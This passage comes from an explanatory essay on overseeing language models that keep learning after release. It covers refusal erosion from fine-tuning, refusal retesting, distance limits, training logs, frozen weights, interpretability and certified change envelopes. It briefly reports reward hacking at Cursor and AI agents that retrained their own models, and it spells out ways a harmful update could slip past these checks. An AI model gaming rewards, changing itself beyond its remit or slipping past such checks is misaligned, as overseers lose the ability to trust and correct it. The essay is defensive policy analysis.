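The evidence for the first claim is strong. Ordinary fine-tuning on Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry questions cut the model's score for following instructions by more than half, although nothing in the questions encouraged it to ignore instructions. General knowledge declined much less. When the model learned to use software tools, its knowledge score fell by 1.5 points and its instruction score by 24.5. A pre-release test of knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

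Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found changes that even a test on the affected subjects could miss. They trained a Qwen model on medical questions and compared its answers to non-medical questions before and after. The update changed about 99 of every 1,000 non-medical answers.

| Change in the answer | Per 1,000 non-medical questions |
|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 44 |
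| From right to wrong | 33 |
| From one wrong answer to another | 22 |

Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a gate based only on average scores would have approved the update, even though it turned 33 correct answers in every 1,000 into wrong ones.

The second claim has less direct support here. Neither SEAL's experiments nor those on self-distillation measured refusals. Usama and Qadir cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training, and by Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning can cause misbehaviour on a wide range of subjects. But Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which isn't harmless data. Developers train models to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests late in training, so the loss of instruction-following is a reason to worry about refusals.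 An operator can't infer from this how quickly refusals would weaken, or whether self-distillation would preserve them.

Refusals are fairly easy to retest. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests at release and 3 per cent a month later. Sending about 760 test requests to each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and software can usually recognise a refusal. An operator could run such a test on every checkpoint, but it would need to include objections that weaken the model's refusals ("I'm a security professional") as well as plain requests. Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to repeat. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires experts to question it at length, which they can't do every night.

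### Whether deployed language models should learn at all

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that frozen models, which would easily avoid these risks, aren't good enough for many systems. They consider systems that still receive a reward after release and work in a world too complex to master beforehand. They say the best system in that situation never stops learning, because no fixed version is the best possible and the system can keep using the reward to find where it falls short.

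Their best example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began using a system that learned from each match between a driver and a passenger. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next, and a concert or conference can shift demand without warning. The system brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods in live service and comparing the results.

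Behdin and colleagues reject the view that frozen systems are safer, arguing that a frozen system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is convincing for a robot arm whose joints wear out, but less so for a chatbot's refusals, which don't weaken while the weights stay the same, although attackers may find new ways around them.

They also limit their claim to rewards that an operator can trust, including accepted code suggestions. Cursor's experience with reward hacking suggests that accepted suggestions are less reliable than they assume. Unlike completed Lyft rides, the harm that a chatbot's refusals prevented cannot be counted.

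In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the interview podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for language models that learn while in use. Developers now train language models on tasks that software can repeat thousands of times, such as adding a feature to a copy of a program. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or the founding of a company that way, so a model has to learn such work from scarce real-world experience. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to answer users, and considers it a waste that the models learn nothing from this.

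He also sets out the opposing view. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but if a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) could hold six months of experience, its weights would not need to change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted by Transformer, expects models at roughly their current level to transform society even without continual learning.

Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 15 million words, or some 20 million tokens, in six months (125 working days). The largest context windows mentioned in Transformer hold 1 to 2 million tokens. However, few jobs consist of non-stop reading, and a model could keep summaries instead of everything it saw. Patel objects that stored experience can't keep growing with every user, and argues that compressing it into weights helps a model generalise. He also notes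 that models tend to get worse when their context becomes very long.

For facts, the measurements favour looking information up over training it into the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, it answered 89 per cent of the questions fully correctly. The model without this extra training scored 91 per cent when given the right article each time, though real search software would sometimes find the wrong one. The case for training is better for skills that nobody has written down, like the patterns a fraud detector learns. Even then, an operator can get much of the benefit from periodic retraining, which Behdin and colleagues accept as a form of continual learning, and still test each checkpoint before anyone uses it.

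### Distance limits, logs and frozen parts

The Oxford initiative proposes several safeguards for models that learn during use, but says none of them is fully developed. The simplest is to limit how much the model may differ from the version that evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it exceeds that limit. The limit could apply to the difference in weights or in answers. Across 256 trained models, Usama and Qadir found that the average difference in answer probabilities on questions outside an update's subject predicted very well how many of those answers had changed.

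An average can hide a rare change, though. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for a particular kind of malware, and the chance that the model complies rises from 1 to 99 per cent. For that request the two models differ by about 4.5 nats. Averaged over all requests, the difference is

4.5 / 100,000 = 0.000045 nats

Ordinary fine-tuning moved Shenfeld and colleagues' model by 1.26 nats on their tool dataset. An operator who set a distance limit loose enough to allow any useful learning would never detect the malware. The operator would have to measure the distance separately on harmful requests, which again requires knowing which requests to test.

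Logs of what the model trained on help people trace harm, though they don't prevent it. If the operator also saves checkpoints, testers can search them for the first faulty version. With 1,000 checkpoints in a row, they can test the middle one, then the middle of the half where the fault began, and so on, finding it in about ten tests. This works only if they know what the fault is and it persists in every later checkpoint. The log then shows which records went into the update that produced the faulty version, but not which of them did the damage, and a harmful record can look ordinary on its own, like the bank's undisputed payments. The log also won't include any training that bypasses the operator's software. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in 2026 on AI agents that had retrained their own models.

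Another proposal is to freeze the parts of the model responsible for safe behaviour and let only other parts learn. Low-rank adaptation, which SEAL used for its updates, is somewhat similar in that it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Google's Titans design combines a frozen core model with a small memory module that changes its weights when it encounters surprising input. An operator can verify in seconds that the frozen file hasn't changed, and can undo everything the model has learned by removing the added weights.

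The frozen and added weights determine the answer together. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever a certain score is above zero. The frozen weights contribute +2, but after a month of learning the added weights contribute −3. The total is −1, so the model complies, even though none of the weights that evaluators examined have changed. Liu warns that it is also hard to tell which part made a mistake when a system has several learning parts.

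### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse requests, software could check those features after every update. Checking, say, 50 features would be much quicker than testing the model on thousands of requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's answers changed.

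Current methods mostly describe a model whose weights are fixed. After an update, the same feature may be spread over different weights, and the software would have to recognise it there. A feature can also survive an update but no longer work as it did. It might still respond to plain requests for malware but not to requests from people who say they work in security, or it might have less effect on later layers of the network. The check would have to cover how the feature affects answers to many kinds of request, which would require much of the work of ordinary testing. Checking that CodeBot still refuses such requests also wouldn't measure the other change in it, its growing knowledge of how to break into computers.

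### Certified change envelopes

Usama and Qadir turn the idea of a predetermined change into something an operator can measure. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is supposed to affect, such as medical questions. This region is the change envelope. The developer publishes a code computed from the declaration, so that nobody can quietly redraw the region afterwards. Then the operator runs a shadow test and counts how often the old and new models make different decisions outside the envelope. The share that differs is the leakage:

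leakage = *P*(the decision changed, given that the input is outside the envelope)

The test only compares two models, so no one needs to know the correct answers. Like the hospital's betting test, it limits the chance of a wrong result, in this case a false certificate, no matter how often the operator checks.

Simply limiting the total share of decisions that change wouldn't work, because a useful update is meant to change some of them. In one case, a new rule applied to 8.9 per cent of requests and changed the decision on 23.7 per cent of those. Even if no decisions changed on other requests, the total change would be 0.089 × 0.237 ≈ 2.1 per cent. A 1 per cent limit on all changes would therefore block an update that worked as intended.

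Ordinary updates did badly on the leakage test. When Usama and Qadir trained models on a new subject or rule by low-rank adaptation, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. Results improved with "anchoring", which trained the model to repeat the old model's decisions on a range of unlabelled requests while it learned the new material. Anchored models could then be certified as having at most 5 per cent leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand requests. On one of the two main models, anchoring removed part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

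A harmful change could still pass in two ways. First, it could lie inside the envelope, where the certificate sets no limit. If CodeBot's developer declares an update about computer security, growing skill at breaking into systems falls within the declared region. Second, it could fit within the 5 per cent allowed outside. That allowance is 50,000 in a million requests, so if 1,000 of the million are harmful and the model starts to comply with all of them, the certificate remains valid. The allowance also adds up across updates, so four certified updates could together change up to 20 per cent of decisions outside all the declared regions.

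A more basic difficulty for chatbots is that even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same request. Computers process requests in groups, and a different grouping slightly changes how numbers are rounded. This alone changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of the old model's replies, and no update earned a certificate on open-ended chat. The method does work for decisions such as a choice between options A and D, so an operator could still use envelopes for a model that sorts insurance claims. Envelopes could perhaps also cover a chatbot's decision whether to refuse a request, if the envelope test used a large sample of harmful requests and a limit much lower than 5 per cent.

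### Who is liable when thousands of copies diverge

The CodeBot described so far is one model that learns from all its users, but a developer could also give each customer a separate copy. Mint's columnist, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion it writes and every correction a partner makes. Such a model could become exceptionally good at finding loopholes, including ones that criminals could exploit.

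He proposes dividing liability as the law does for electricity, where the power company is responsible for the supply up to the meter and the household for the wiring and appliances behind it. Similarly, a developer would have to build safety training that survives further learning, but would then owe nothing for what a customer's copy learned later. The customer would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for any harm even if it had taken every precaution.

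This would let victims know whom to sue. It would also give customers, who choose much of what their copies learn from, a reason to be careful. But the developer of a learning model designs the rule by which every copy changes, whereas a household's appliances don't alter the electricity that a power station supplies. A small clinic has little chance of finding a fault that the developer's own tests missed. The proposal also depends on deciding whether the safety training was durable enough, which the experiments above don't settle.

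Comparing copies could help a court decide who is at fault. Suppose 5,000 clinics start with the same checkpoint, and one copy recommends a dangerous dose. If the original checkpoint gives the same answer, the fault was there before the clinic trained it. If it doesn't, investigators can ask the other copies the same question. A fault in three copies suggests that something went wrong at those clinics, while a fault in 2,000 suggests that ordinary medical records can damage the model and that the developer should have discovered this before selling it. The cause can also be a combination of the two, which is why the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects blame to become harder to assign.

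Such a comparison requires the original checkpoint, the faulty copy from the day of the harm, and the log of what it had learned by then. A clinic whose copy changes daily would have to save a version every day, and its training log would contain patients' records that privacy law may require it to delete. Giving each of the 5,000 copies the 760 refusal questions would also mean grading 3.8 million answers after every update. The developer has the software to do that and most clinics don't, so a rule that ended the developer's responsibility at delivery would leave the testing to the clinics, which are less able to do it.
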